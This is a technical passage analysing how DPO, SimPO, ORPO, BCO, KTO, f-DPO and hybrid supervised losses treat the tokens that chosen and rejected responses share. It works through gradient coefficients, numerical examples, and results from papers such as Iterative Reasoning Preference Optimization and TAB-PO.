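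The distinction decides whether the shared tokens cancel. If $P$ were the probability of the whole response, $1 - P$ would be almost exactly 1 for any long response. The log-odds would then be almost equal to the summed log-probability, and the shared tokens would cancel almost perfectly. With the averaged $P$, differentiating the log-odds with respect to one token's log-probability gives

$$\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{m(1-P)}.$$

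The prefix coefficient is therefore

$$\frac{1}{m(1-P_w)} - \frac{1}{n(1-P_l)}.$$

Suppose both responses have 100 tokens, with $P_w = 0.6$ and $P_l = 0.5$. In ORPO, a shared token has weight 1/40 = 0.025 in the chosen response and 1/50 = 0.020 in the rejected one, so its coefficient is 0.005. SimPO would cancel the token because the lengths are equal. With equal lengths, ORPO would cancel it only if the averages $P_w$ and $P_l$ were also equal.

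When the lengths are equal, the sign of the coefficient depends on which response the model currently assigns the higher probability. Swapping the two values of $P$ changes the coefficient to −0.005. It also raises the pair's weight from 0.4 to 0.6, because the rejected response now has the higher probability. ORPO's preference term therefore lowers the probability of shared tokens in the pairs that it weights most heavily.

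When the lengths differ, the two influences can reinforce or offset each other. They reinforce each other for the pencil pair, because the untrained model's averages correspond to $P_w = 0.77$ and $P_l = 0.72$ and the chosen response is also shorter. The coefficient is 0.014, about a third of the weight of a chosen token, compared with a sixth under SimPO. The shared tokens would cancel if $P_w$ were 0.70 and $P_l$ were 0.75, since 100 × 0.30 = 120 × 0.25.

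Two small errors in the paper could mislead anyone who implements the gradient by hand. The printed formula omits the loss's minus sign, so it gives the direction that increases $\log \sigma$ and decreases the loss. The factor $1/(1-P)$ grows with $P$, from 1.1 at $P = 0.1$ to 10 at $P = 0.9$, but the paper describes it as amplifying the gradient when $P$ is low.

Zhao and colleagues relate ORPO to SimPO through an inequality. If the chosen response has at least as high an average log-probability as the rejected one, then

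$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} \le -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\log P_w - \log P_l}{1 - P_l}\right).$$

The right-hand side is a SimPO loss with $\gamma = 0$ and $\beta = 1/(1 - P_l)$, so $\beta$ varies from pair to pair. In the example with two 100-token responses, ORPO's preference term is 0.511 and the bound is 0.527.

The bound is a less reliable guide to the gradient. With $\beta$ held constant, the bound's prefix coefficient is zero at equal lengths. But $\beta$ depends on $P_l$, which includes the shared tokens. Differentiating through $\beta$ gives a coefficient of 0.0036, which has the right sign but is below ORPO's 0.005. ORPO is therefore close to SimPO as a way of ranking responses, but we can't use the comparison to tell whether the shared tokens cancel.

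Hong and colleagues compared the odds ratio with the plain ratio $P_w/P_l$, whose prefix coefficient is $\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}$. In training on UltraFeedback, the plain ratio quickly drove the rejected responses' log-probabilities below −4, while the odds ratio did so only after the model had begun to overfit. They prefer the odds ratio because it suppresses rejected responses less severely. The experiment changed the weights on every token, so it doesn't isolate any effect on shared tokens.

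### Separate terms for the two responses

In all the losses so far, a single weight multiplies the whole pair. Other losses score each response in a separate term. One reason is that a margin specifies how the two responses should differ but not what should happen to each of them, as *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* argues. Another is that many datasets contain individual ratings instead of pairs.

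Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, train the language model as a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones. Write $r^w$ and $r^l$ for the two rewards, each equal to $\beta$ times the response's summed log-ratio. For a pair, the loss of their method, BCO, is

$$-\log \sigma(r^w - \delta) - \log \sigma\big(-(r^l - \delta)\big),$$

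where $\delta$ is an offset. The rewards are additive over tokens, and each shared token contributes equally to both. But the derivative pushes the chosen reward up with strength $\sigma(\delta - r^w)$ and the rejected reward down with strength $\sigma(r^l - \delta)$. Apart from the factor $\beta$, the prefix coefficient is the difference,

$$\sigma(\delta - r^w) - \sigma(r^l - \delta).$$

With $\delta = 0$ and rewards of 0.2 and −1.8, the upward push is 0.450 and the downward push is 0.142, so the shared tokens get a net upward push of 0.308. DPO would push both ways with strength $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$, and the two pushes would cancel on the shared tokens.

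The two pushes are equal when $\delta - r^w = r^l - \delta$, which means that $\delta$ is the midpoint of the two rewards. In this example the midpoint is −0.8, and both pushes are then 0.269. Substituting the midpoint into the loss gives

$$-2\log \sigma\left(\frac{r^w - r^l}{2}\right),$$

which depends only on the margin, so cancellation returns.

Jung and colleagues arrive at the same midpoint for a different reason. They prove that the BCO loss is always greater than the DPO loss, and that the midpoint minimises the error term in their bound. In the example, using the midpoint lowers the BCO loss from 0.75 to 0.63, while the DPO loss is 0.13. But in practice they use one offset for the whole dataset, a moving average of the midpoint between the mean reward of good responses and the mean reward of bad ones. Most pairs have a different midpoint, so their shared tokens don't cancel exactly.

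The leftover push on the shared prefix depends on the prefix's current log-ratio. The table varies only that log-ratio for the pencil pair, with $\beta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0$, and suffix log-ratios of 3 and −5.

| Prefix log-ratio | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Push up | Push down | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.525 | 0.289 | +0.236 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.426 | 0.378 | +0.048 |
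| 4 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.332 | 0.475 | −0.143 |

BCO raises the prefix's probability after it has fallen far and lowers it after it has risen far. DPO makes no such correction, because its shared terms cancel however far the prefix's probability has drifted. BCO's balance point depends on the suffixes. With the rejected suffix's log-ratio at −5, the prefix is in balance at a log-ratio of 1. If the rejected suffix's log-ratio fell to −25, the prefix would be in balance at 11, well above its level under the reference model. BCO's correction also acts equally on every shared token's log-probability, so it doesn't target the tokens that need it.

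In experiments on paired data, the classifier loss without an offset did worse than DPO. Adding the offset improved it for both models on both datasets, and it then outperformed DPO in two of the four combinations. This fits the theory, but the offset also changes the weights on the suffixes.

For unpaired data, BCO also multiplies each bad response's term by an estimate of how many times as common its prompt is among the good responses as among the bad ones. If the estimate is 2, the good response's push on a shared token starts at 0.5 and the bad response's at 1.0, so they don't cancel even at the first update. The two responses may also fall in different batches, or the data may contain only one of them.

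Other losses in this group balance the two responses differently:

- **KTO.** *KTO* (2024) introduced a loss that learns from a good-or-bad label for each response. In the form that Zhao and colleagues give, its terms are $-\lambda_w\sigma(r^w - z)$ and $-\lambda_l\sigma(z - r^l)$, where $z$ is a reference point and the two $\lambda$s are constants. With equal constants and a fixed $z$, the pushes match when both rewards are equally far from $z$. KTO's restoring force fades at a distance, because the slope of the sigmoid shrinks in both directions. With $z = 0$, $\lambda_w = \lambda_l = 1$ and rewards of −4 and −6, the net push is only +0.015, compared with +0.98 in BCO with $\delta = 0$.
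- **SPPO.** According to Hugging Face, this loss moves the chosen reward towards 1/2 and the rejected reward towards −1/2. If it uses squared distances, the net push on a shared token is proportional to $-(r^w + r^l)$, so the token cancels when the rewards add up to zero.
- **NCA.** *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) reports that its pairwise loss, which acts on each response's absolute likelihood, outperformed DPO on complex reasoning tasks by preventing the likelihood of the data from falling.
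- **APO.** This method has one version, APO-zero, that raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, and another, APO-down, that lowers both. APO-down therefore pushes the shared tokens down as well.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) compared the two APO versions with DPO. On every dataset, APO-zero produced the highest rewards for both chosen and rejected responses, and APO-down produced the lowest. DPO's rewards were close to APO-zero's in the first steps and to APO-down's for the rest of training. Separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses can thus control the overall level of the rewards, which DPO doesn't constrain. The rewards were measured over whole responses, so they don't show how much of the change came from shared tokens.

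### Replacing the reverse KL penalty

DPO's log-ratio comes from the RLHF objective, which penalises the trained model for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, one of many ways to measure the difference between two probability distributions. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derive a version of DPO for a wider family, the $f$-divergences, each of which has its own convex function $f$. In their method, f-DPO, a response's score is $\beta f'(u)$, where

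$$u = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \exp\Big(\sum_t a_t\Big).$$

The derivation requires $f'$ to be invertible and undefined at zero, which rules out total variation and chi-squared divergence.

Since $u$ is the exponential of the summed log-ratios, the derivative of $f'(u)$ with respect to any one token's log-ratio is $u f''(u)$, so every token in the response has this weight. The two copies of a shared token always have the same weight only if $u f''(u)$ is the same constant for every $u$. Integrating gives $f'(u) = c\log u + d$, which is reverse KL up to a scale and a constant. Every other divergence in the family gives a score that isn't additive over tokens.

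The table compares the earlier Jensen–Shannon result with the other divergences that Wang and colleagues study. The last column uses the pencil pair partway through training, when the responses' log-ratios are 7 and −1. The coefficients leave out the factor $\beta$.

| Divergence | $f'(u)$ | Weight of each token | Prefix coefficient for the pencil pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | $\log u + 1$ | 1 | 0 |
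| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | $(1 - u^{-\alpha})/\alpha$ | $u^{-\alpha}$ | −1.62 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | $\frac{1}{1+u}$ | −0.73 |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | $1/u$ | −2.72 |

All the coefficients are zero at the start of training, when $u = 1$ for both responses. Later, the three alternatives to reverse KL give a smaller weight to the response with the larger $u$, so once that is the chosen response, all three push down the probability of the shared tokens.

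Forward KL shows why. Its prefix coefficient is $1/u_w - 1/u_l$, and its margin, before multiplication by $\beta$, is $1/u_l - 1/u_w$, so the coefficient is exactly the negative of the margin. If $A$ is the prefix's log-ratio and $B_w$ and $B_l$ are those of the suffixes, the margin is

$$e^{-A}\left(e^{-B_l} - e^{-B_w}\right).$$

The prefix now multiplies the margin instead of canceling. Lowering $A$ by 1 makes a positive margin 2.7 times as large, although the model is no better at telling the two suffixes apart. Masking the prefix raises the pencil pair's margin from 2.7 to 148, which reduces the pair's weight from 0.43 to almost zero when $\beta = 0.1$.

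Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Preference accuracy was 67.2% with reverse KL, 66.8% with Jensen–Shannon and 54.3% with forward KL. The diversity of the responses increased in the same order. Wang and colleagues attribute this trade-off to reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on a few likely responses and forward KL's tendency to cover many. The non-additive score may also explain forward KL's low accuracy, because it changes how strongly each pair affects training. The two explanations are hard to separate without a run that holds the weights on the suffixes fixed.

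### Comparison of the losses

Training code can also combine several losses, and the net push on a shared token is then the sum of their contributions. Hugging Face gives an example that weights DPO by 0.8, paired BCO by 0.2 and a supervised loss by 1.0. The DPO part adds no direct push on the shared tokens, so all the direct push on them comes from the other two losses.

Testing only the first training batch isn't enough for BCO, KTO or f-DPO, because their shared tokens can cancel at the start and stop cancelling later. The numerical check described earlier will detect this if its input includes log-probabilities that differ from the reference model's. With the BCO rewards of 0.2 and −1.8, for example, the measured imbalance is 0.68.

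In the table below, "start" means the trained model still matches the reference model, if the loss uses one. The coefficients leave out $\beta$ and any weight that applies to the whole pair. The BCO and KTO rows assume paired data, and the KTO row also assumes $\lambda_w = \lambda_l = 1$ and a fixed $z$.

| Loss | Score additive over tokens? | Equal weights for a shared token? | Prefix coefficient at the start | Prefix coefficient later |
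|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summed IPO | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| CPO's preference term, SimPO without length normalisation | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| SimPO, length-normalised DPO, averaged IPO | Yes | Only if $m = n$ | $\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}$ | $\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}$ |
| ORPO's odds-ratio term | No | Only if $m(1-P_w) = n(1-P_l)$ | $\frac{1}{m(1-P_w)} - \frac{1}{n(1-P_l)}$ | Same formula, but $P_w$ and $P_l$ change |
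| BCO | Yes | Only if $\delta$ is the midpoint of the rewards | 0 if $\delta = 0$ | $\sigma(\delta - r^w) - \sigma(r^l - \delta)$ |
| KTO | Yes | Only if both rewards are equally far from $z$ | 0 | $\sigma'(r^w - z) - \sigma'(r^l - z)$ |
| f-DPO, Jensen–Shannon | No | Only if $u_w = u_l$ | 0 | $\frac{1}{1+u_w} - \frac{1}{1+u_l}$ |
| f-DPO, α-divergence | No | Only if $u_w = u_l$ | 0 | $u_w^{-\alpha} - u_l^{-\alpha}$ |
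| f-DPO, forward KL | No | Only if $u_w = u_l$ | 0 | $\frac{1}{u_w} - \frac{1}{u_l}$ |

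## Adding a supervised loss on the chosen response

A preference margin compares two responses, so it says little about how likely the model should make the text they share. Hybrid losses add a term that raises the likelihood of the chosen response on its own. The usual choice is the negative log-likelihood, which is the loss of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With an average over the chosen tokens and a constant weight $\alpha$, the hybrid loss for one pair is

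$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w).$$

*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that ranking correct solutions above wrong ones is not enough for reasoning tasks, because the correct solutions must also become likely. In its DPO runs, the reward of the chosen responses stopped growing late in training, while the reward of the rejected responses dropped sharply.

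### The push on a shared token

The gradient of the hybrid loss has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} g_t^w - \sum_{t=k+1}^{n} g_t^l\right] - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} g_t^w.$$

The first part is the plain DPO gradient, in which the shared tokens still cancel. The second adds $\alpha/m$ to the weight of every chosen token. The rejected response doesn't appear in it, so nothing offsets the push on the shared tokens, and each of them ends up with a net weight of $\alpha/m$. This push is always upwards, whichever response is longer. (The weights in this section include $\beta$ and the pair's weight, because the supervised term lies outside the margin.)

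For the pencil pair with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the supervised term gives each chosen token a weight of 0.01. At zero margin, DPO adds 0.05 to each chosen suffix token and −0.05 to each rejected suffix token. Summed over tokens, the absolute weights are 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 for the prefix, 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 for the chosen suffix and 40 × 0.05 = 2.0 for the rejected suffix, so the prefix has 20% of the total.

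| DPO margin | Pair's weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ | Shared token | Chosen suffix token | Rejected suffix token | Prefix share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.010 | +0.060 | −0.050 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.31 | +0.010 | +0.041 | −0.031 | 28% |
| 22 | 0.10 | +0.010 | +0.020 | −0.010 | 50% |
| 46 | 0.01 | +0.010 | +0.011 | −0.001 | 75% |

The prefix share grows because the DPO part fades as the margin widens, while $\alpha/m$ stays constant. Writing $s$ for the pair's weight, the share is

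$$\frac{\alpha k/m}{\alpha + \beta s\,(m + n - 2k)},$$

which approaches $k/m$, or 80% here, as $s$ approaches zero. By then the pair provides almost nothing but supervised training.

As with length normalisation, these are weights, not gradient sizes, so in a routine prefix most of the gradient comes from the few tokens the model predicts with low confidence.

At the divergence point, the supervised term also restores a small downward push on the rest of the vocabulary. If the model gives 69 a probability of 0.6 and 79 a probability of 0.3, the combined push at the start of training is 0.054 upward on the logit of 69, 0.053 downward on the logit of 79, and 0.001 downward on all other logits together.

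The earlier numerical check works here if it is run twice. The net slope on every shared token should be zero with $\alpha = 0$ and $-1/m$ with $\alpha = 1$. (A negative slope of the loss means that training raises the token's probability.) If the check were run only once, with the full loss, a failed cancellation could come from either the supervised term or a fault in the preference term, and the result wouldn't distinguish them.

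### Both likelihoods can rise

Adding the supervised term to the earlier first-order analysis shows how far it counteracts a falling chosen likelihood. Let $\rho = \alpha/(m\beta s)$ be the weight of the supervised term relative to DPO's weight on a suffix token. In the same units as before, one step changes the two log-probabilities by

$$\text{chosen: } (1 + \rho)\,\|G^w\|^2 - G^w \cdot G^l, \qquad \text{rejected: } (1 + \rho)\,G^w \cdot G^l - \|G^l\|^2.$$

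In the earlier example where both responses became less likely, the squared lengths were 4 and 9 and the dot product was 5. DPO alone changed the chosen response by −1 and the rejected response by −4. For a pair with the token counts of the pencil pair, $\rho$ starts at 0.2 and the changes become −0.2 and −3, so the chosen response still loses likelihood, but more slowly. When the pair's weight has dropped to 0.1, $\rho$ is 1 and the changes are +3 and +1, so both responses become more likely.

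*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports an earlier result of the second kind, in which the added loss raised the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses. This needn't be harmful, since the margin still grows in both cases above. But it grows more slowly than under DPO alone, because two responses to the same prompt usually share gradients, so a supervised step on one tends to raise the other.

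### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this averaged hybrid loss to train Llama-2-70B-Chat on problems with known answers. The model generated up to 30 solutions for each problem. The researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't, trained on the pairs, and repeated the process with the new model, which also became the next reference model. They tuned both constants on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and chose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the values in the pencil example.

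The table gives test accuracy on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems) after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised, on chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the supervised term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

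The hybrid loss did best on all three benchmarks, and supervised training before DPO did not match it. How much each part of the loss contributed varied by benchmark. Supervised training alone came within a percentage point of the hybrid on MATH, while DPO came close on ARC-Challenge. Further training rounds raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.6% by the fourth.

On GSM8K, as expected, plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely and the hybrid made them more likely. Supervised training alone made the rejected solutions more likely too, almost as likely as the chosen ones, and Pang and colleagues suggest that this is why it fell short. The hybrid made the rejected solutions less likely.

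These gains come from the whole supervised term, not just its effect on the shared prefix. Solutions that a model samples separately probably share only a short opening, which would put most of the term's weight on the chosen suffixes. The pairs were also mostly the model's own output, and Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the responses come from elsewhere.

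In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object that the supervised term takes over training. They calculate that with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, it outweighs the DPO part of the chosen response's gradient by at least a factor of 10. Their formula sums the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, so each chosen token gets a supervised weight of 1, against at most 0.1 from DPO. If the log-probabilities are averaged, as in Pang and colleagues' loss, each token in a 100-token response gets a supervised weight of 0.01. DPO's weight on a chosen suffix token is five times as large at the start, and the two are equal only when the pair's weight has dropped to 0.1. Cho, Oh and colleagues are right about the direction of change, but their factor of 10 doesn't apply to the averaged loss.

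### Sums and averages in other hybrid losses

Published values of $\alpha$ are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each implementation averages the loss. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* (2025), from a library for training language models, has separate switches for averaging the preference scores and the supervised loss. With a supervised weight of 1, turning off the second switch raises the push on each shared token of the pencil pair from 0.01 to 1. For ordinary supervised training, the same file uses a third convention, dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch so that every token has the same weight regardless of the length of its response.

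Averaging the preference scores as well adds the coefficient from length normalisation, and the total becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{m} + \beta s\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

This is usually positive because of the supervised term, but it turns negative if the chosen response is longer and $\beta s\,(m - n)/n$ exceeds $\alpha$. With the pencil labels swapped and $\alpha = 1$, this requires a $\beta$ above 10 at the start of training. Such values occur, since a length-normalised loss needs a $\beta$ of around 11 on this pair to match the strength of summed DPO with $\beta = 0.1$.

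CPO includes a supervised term by design. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* describes it as the sum of the SFT loss and a DPO loss without the reference model. The shared tokens cancel in the preference term, so only the supervised term pushes on them directly. The pencil pair starts with a weight of 0.20 under CPO. If the supervised term has weight 1 and is an average, the prefix gets 37% of the absolute weight at the start. If it is a sum, the prefix gets 79%, and the preference term hardly matters for this pair.

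In ORPO, the odds-ratio term has its own prefix coefficient, which can be negative. Suppose ORPO's supervised term is also an average and $\lambda$, the odds-ratio term's multiplier, is 0.1. For the pencil pair, a shared token then gets 0.0100 from the supervised term and 0.0006 from the odds-ratio term. With the labels swapped, it gets 0.0083 and −0.0008, respectively, and the odds-ratio term would outweigh the supervised term and push the shared tokens down only if $\lambda$ were above about 1.

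The weighted combination of DPO, BCO and a supervised loss in Hugging Face's example behaves similarly. The strongest downward push on a shared token in the earlier BCO table was −0.143. Multiplying that by $\beta = 0.1$ and BCO's weight of 0.2 gives −0.003, less than a third the size of the 0.01 from an averaged supervised term.

### Penalties inside the margin

DPO-Positive, the modified loss from *Smaug*, acts only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. With $r^w$ and $r^l$ for the two rewards, as in BCO, Cho and colleagues give an objective equivalent to the loss

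$$-\log \sigma\big(r^w - r^l - \lambda \max(0, -r^w)\big).$$

While $r^w$ is positive, this is plain DPO and the shared tokens cancel. Once $r^w$ is negative, the penalty equals $-\lambda r^w$, and the expression inside the sigmoid becomes

$$(1 + \lambda)\,r^w - r^l.$$

A shared token now has weight $1 + \lambda$ in the chosen response and 1 in the rejected one, so its prefix coefficient is $\lambda$ before multiplying by $\beta$ and the pair's weight.

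Suppose the pencil pair's prefix has a log-ratio of −10 and the suffixes have log-ratios of 3 and −5, as before. The chosen response's log-ratio is then −7, so the penalty applies. With $\beta = 0.1$ and, for illustration, $\lambda = 5$, the expression inside the sigmoid is −2.7 and the pair's weight is 0.94. Each shared token gets an upward push of 0.47, compared with 0.01 from the averaged supervised term, and the prefix has 71% of the absolute weight. The push on the prefix stops when the chosen response's log-ratio returns to zero.

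The penalty depends only on the response's total log-ratio. If the chosen suffix had a log-ratio of 12 instead of 3, the total would be +2, and the penalty would do nothing to raise the prefix's probability, even though that probability had fallen just as much. At the first training step, $r^w$ is exactly zero, where the maximum has a kink, so the derivative depends on the software's convention. A numerical test should therefore use log-ratios clearly above and below zero.

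Cho and colleagues point out that training can still push the DPO-Positive loss toward its minimum by making the rejected response ever less likely, without making the chosen one more likely. Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the margin with a weighted average of the trained model's probability (weight $q$) and the reference model's (weight $1 - q$). Lowering the rejected probability then brings diminishing returns. They prove that, for a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least $1 - q$ times its reference probability if every training step lowers the loss.

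Bounded-DPO has no supervised term, yet it also pushes the shared tokens up. Differentiating the mixture gives each rejected token a weight of $qu/(qu + 1 - q)$, where $u$ is the rejected response's probability relative to the reference model. The chosen tokens keep a weight of 1, so the prefix coefficient is

$$\frac{1 - q}{qu + 1 - q}.$$

With $q = 0.5$, it is 0.5 at the start and approaches 1 as the rejected response becomes unlikely.

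### TAB-PO's confidence gate

The losses described so far treat all the shared tokens of a pair alike. TAB-PO, which Fodeh and colleagues designed for extracting structured records, raises the probability of only those tokens to which the model assigns low probability. One of its two tasks, PV-Miner, is to mark passages in messages between patients and healthcare providers and give each passage a broad label (a Code) and a narrower one (a Sub-code).

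In one of their examples, a doctor writes "No worries! Thank you for letting me know" and closes with "Best wishes". The correct output has three records, labelled connection, gratitude and sign-off. Suppose the rejected output gets only the third label wrong, and the model gives the correct second label a probability of only 0.4. The second label is part of the shared prefix, so DPO does not directly raise its probability.

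TAB-PO adds a supervised term for such tokens. A chosen token passes the gate if its current probability is below a threshold $\tau$. If $G$ tokens pass, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - \frac{\alpha}{\max(1, G)} \sum_{t\,:\,p_t < \tau} \log \pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w),$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability. (Fodeh and colleagues write $\lambda$ for the weight $\alpha$.) The code treats the gate as a constant when it differentiates. A shared token that passes has a net weight of $\alpha/G$, and one that doesn't pass still cancels. With $\tau = 1$, practically every token would pass, and the loss would be the ordinary averaged hybrid.

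The gate concentrates the supervised weight on fewer tokens without reducing the total. Suppose ten tokens of the chosen pencil solution are below the threshold, four of them in the shared prefix. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each of the ten gets a weight of 0.05, whereas an ordinary average would give every token in the solution 0.005. If only one token passes, it gets the full 0.5. In training, the gate selected labels and other decisive tokens most often, especially early on, and routine formatting less often.

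About 40% of the preference pairs came from ambiguities that experts noted during annotation. For the rest, Fodeh and colleagues ran the supervised model on held-out validation data and counted which labels it confused. They then introduced similar mistakes into correct outputs, sampling records with frequently confused labels more often and wrong labels in proportion to the counts.

### Results against DPO, DPO-Positive and IPO

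The second task, SciERC, is to extract scientific terms from research texts, the relations between them, and the mentions that refer to the same thing (coreference). Fodeh and colleagues tested six Llama and Qwen models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and ran each method three times. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. The table shows the average F1 over the six models for the four measures that depend most on choosing the right label or link.

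| Method | PV-Miner, Code | PV-Miner, Sub-code | SciERC, relations | SciERC, coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 77.4 | 72.6 | 42.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 76.8 | 73.0 | 43.4 | 34.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 77.1 | 73.5 | 44.2 | 35.5 |
| IPO | 35.1 | 28.3 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| TAB-PO | 81.9 | 78.9 | 50.7 | 43.5 |

TAB-PO leads DPO by 5 to 9 points, and DPO-Positive leads it by less than 1. This may be because DPO-Positive's penalty applies to the chosen response's total log-probability, so it can miss a few uncertain labels in a long output. Across all models and measures, TAB-PO beat the best of six other preference losses in 39 of 42 comparisons.

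The results don't show how much of the lead comes from shared tokens, because the gate also selects tokens after the responses diverge. A run with the gate closed for the shared prefix would separate the two contributions. The comparison also omitted the most obvious baseline, DPO with an ordinary averaged supervised loss.

IPO's collapse on PV-Miner is hard to interpret. Its Sub-code score was 51.5 with the smallest Qwen model and 3.2 with the largest Llama, yet on SciERC its scores stayed close to those of supervised training. Fodeh and colleagues don't say whether their IPO baseline sums or averages the log-ratios. Averaging them while keeping a target meant for sums could require impossible margins and ruin the model. But SciERC outputs run to 3,112 tokens and PV-Miner outputs only to 1,140, so the same mistake should make the target at least as hard to reach on SciERC. Differences in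 learning rate or training length might explain the contrast. Without the implementation, neither result is evidence about how IPO treats shared tokens.

### Threshold, weight and length normalisation

Fodeh and colleagues used a threshold of 0.87, a supervised weight of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.5$ by default, then varied them one at a time. The PV-Miner scores below match those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model in the main comparison, and that model's supervised and DPO baselines are included.

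| Setting | Code | Sub-code |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 75.1 | 69.6 |
| DPO | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| TAB-PO, standard settings | 80.5 | 78.1 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 61.6 | 48.6 |
| Threshold 0.50 | 78.5 | 76.5 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 80.3 | 77.9 |
| Weight 0.1 | 79.1 | 77.0 |
| Weight 2.0 | 81.6 | 80.8 |

Raising the threshold from 0.87 to 0.95 made almost no difference, so a precise gate may not be essential. An ordinary average over all the chosen tokens might work nearly as well, though only an experiment could confirm this. Changing the weight also had little effect. Cutting it to a fifth lowered the average score across measures by about one point on each task, and quadrupling it improved all the PV-Miner scores while leaving SciERC roughly unchanged.

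At the lowest threshold, the gate selects hardly any tokens, so the method should perform much like plain DPO, but its Sub-code score was 22 points below DPO's. On SciERC, the coreference score fell from 35.1 to 23.7, also below DPO's. Fodeh and colleagues conclude that the supervised term has to act on the right tokens with enough strength. Lack of strength is unlikely to explain these low scores, though, because the method did well with a weight of 0.1.

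The division by $G$ is another possible explanation. With a threshold of 0.25, perhaps one or two tokens in an output are selected, and they share the full weight of 0.5. If only one is selected, its weight is twice the initial DPO weight of a suffix token, which is 0.25 at $\beta = 0.5$. Target tokens to which the model still assigns such low probability after supervised training may include annotation errors and arbitrary choices. Dividing by the response length instead of $G$ would test this explanation, because the total supervised weight would then be smaller when fewer tokens are selected.

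With TAB-PO's optional length normalisation, a shared token of weight $w_t$ has a coefficient of $w_t(1/Z^w - 1/Z^l)$ in the preference margin, where $Z^w$ and $Z^l$ are the total token weights of the chosen and rejected outputs. Swapping one label for another barely changes the total, so the coefficient is close to zero. The coefficient is negative when the rejected output is missing a record, because the chosen output is then longer, and positive when the rejected output has an extra record. If every token has weight 1, a 300-token chosen output and a 270-token rejected one give a coefficient of −0.0004. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.5$, that amounts to a push of −0.0001, compared with 0.05 for a selected token when ten pass the gate.

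The F1 changes from adding this normalisation were mixed:

| Task | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| PV-Miner | Code | +1.30 |
| PV-Miner | Sub-code | +0.24 |
| PV-Miner | Text spans | +1.08 |
| SciERC | Entities | +0.34 |
| SciERC | Relations | +0.30 |
| SciERC | Text spans | +0.65 |
| SciERC | Coreference | −0.28 |

Like the SimPO ablation, these results don't isolate the effect of the prefix coefficient, because normalisation also changes the weights on the suffixes.

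### When the shared text is wrong

A preference label only means that the chosen response is better than the rejected one. Adding a supervised loss also assumes that the chosen response is worth imitating. This is reasonable for PV-Miner and SciERC, where the chosen outputs are based on expert annotation, so the practitioner wants to raise the probability of a shared label that the model is uncertain about.

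Checking only the final answer gives weaker assurance. Suppose both pencil solutions begin by misreading the problem as 12 boxes of 7 pencils. The product is still 84, so the chosen solution arrives at 23 and passes the check. DPO doesn't directly change the probability of the misreading, because it is in the shared prefix, but the hybrid loss raises the probability of every token in it. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that some chosen solutions will have reached the right answer by luck. Accuracy rose anyway, so a moderate number of flawed solutions didn't cancel the benefit there.

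The risk is greater when the chosen response is only the better of two poor ones, as can happen with chat data. A gate could increase the risk, since a model may be unsure of a token because the token is wrong. Cho and colleagues add that a dominant supervised term can cause overfitting and pull the model away from the reference model. In their plots of the loss for a single pair, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or less left DPO's behaviour essentially unchanged, 1 corrected it, and 10 pulled the model far from the reference. Those values apply to a summed supervised loss.

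If the shared text is unverified but the chosen suffix is trustworthy, the supervised term can start where the two responses diverge. Each chosen suffix token keeps its extra weight of $\alpha/m$, and the prefix coefficient returns to zero. If the suffix is doubtful too, it is safer to omit the supervised term and monitor the chosen response's log-probability during training.

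## Correcting for length without moving the shared prefix

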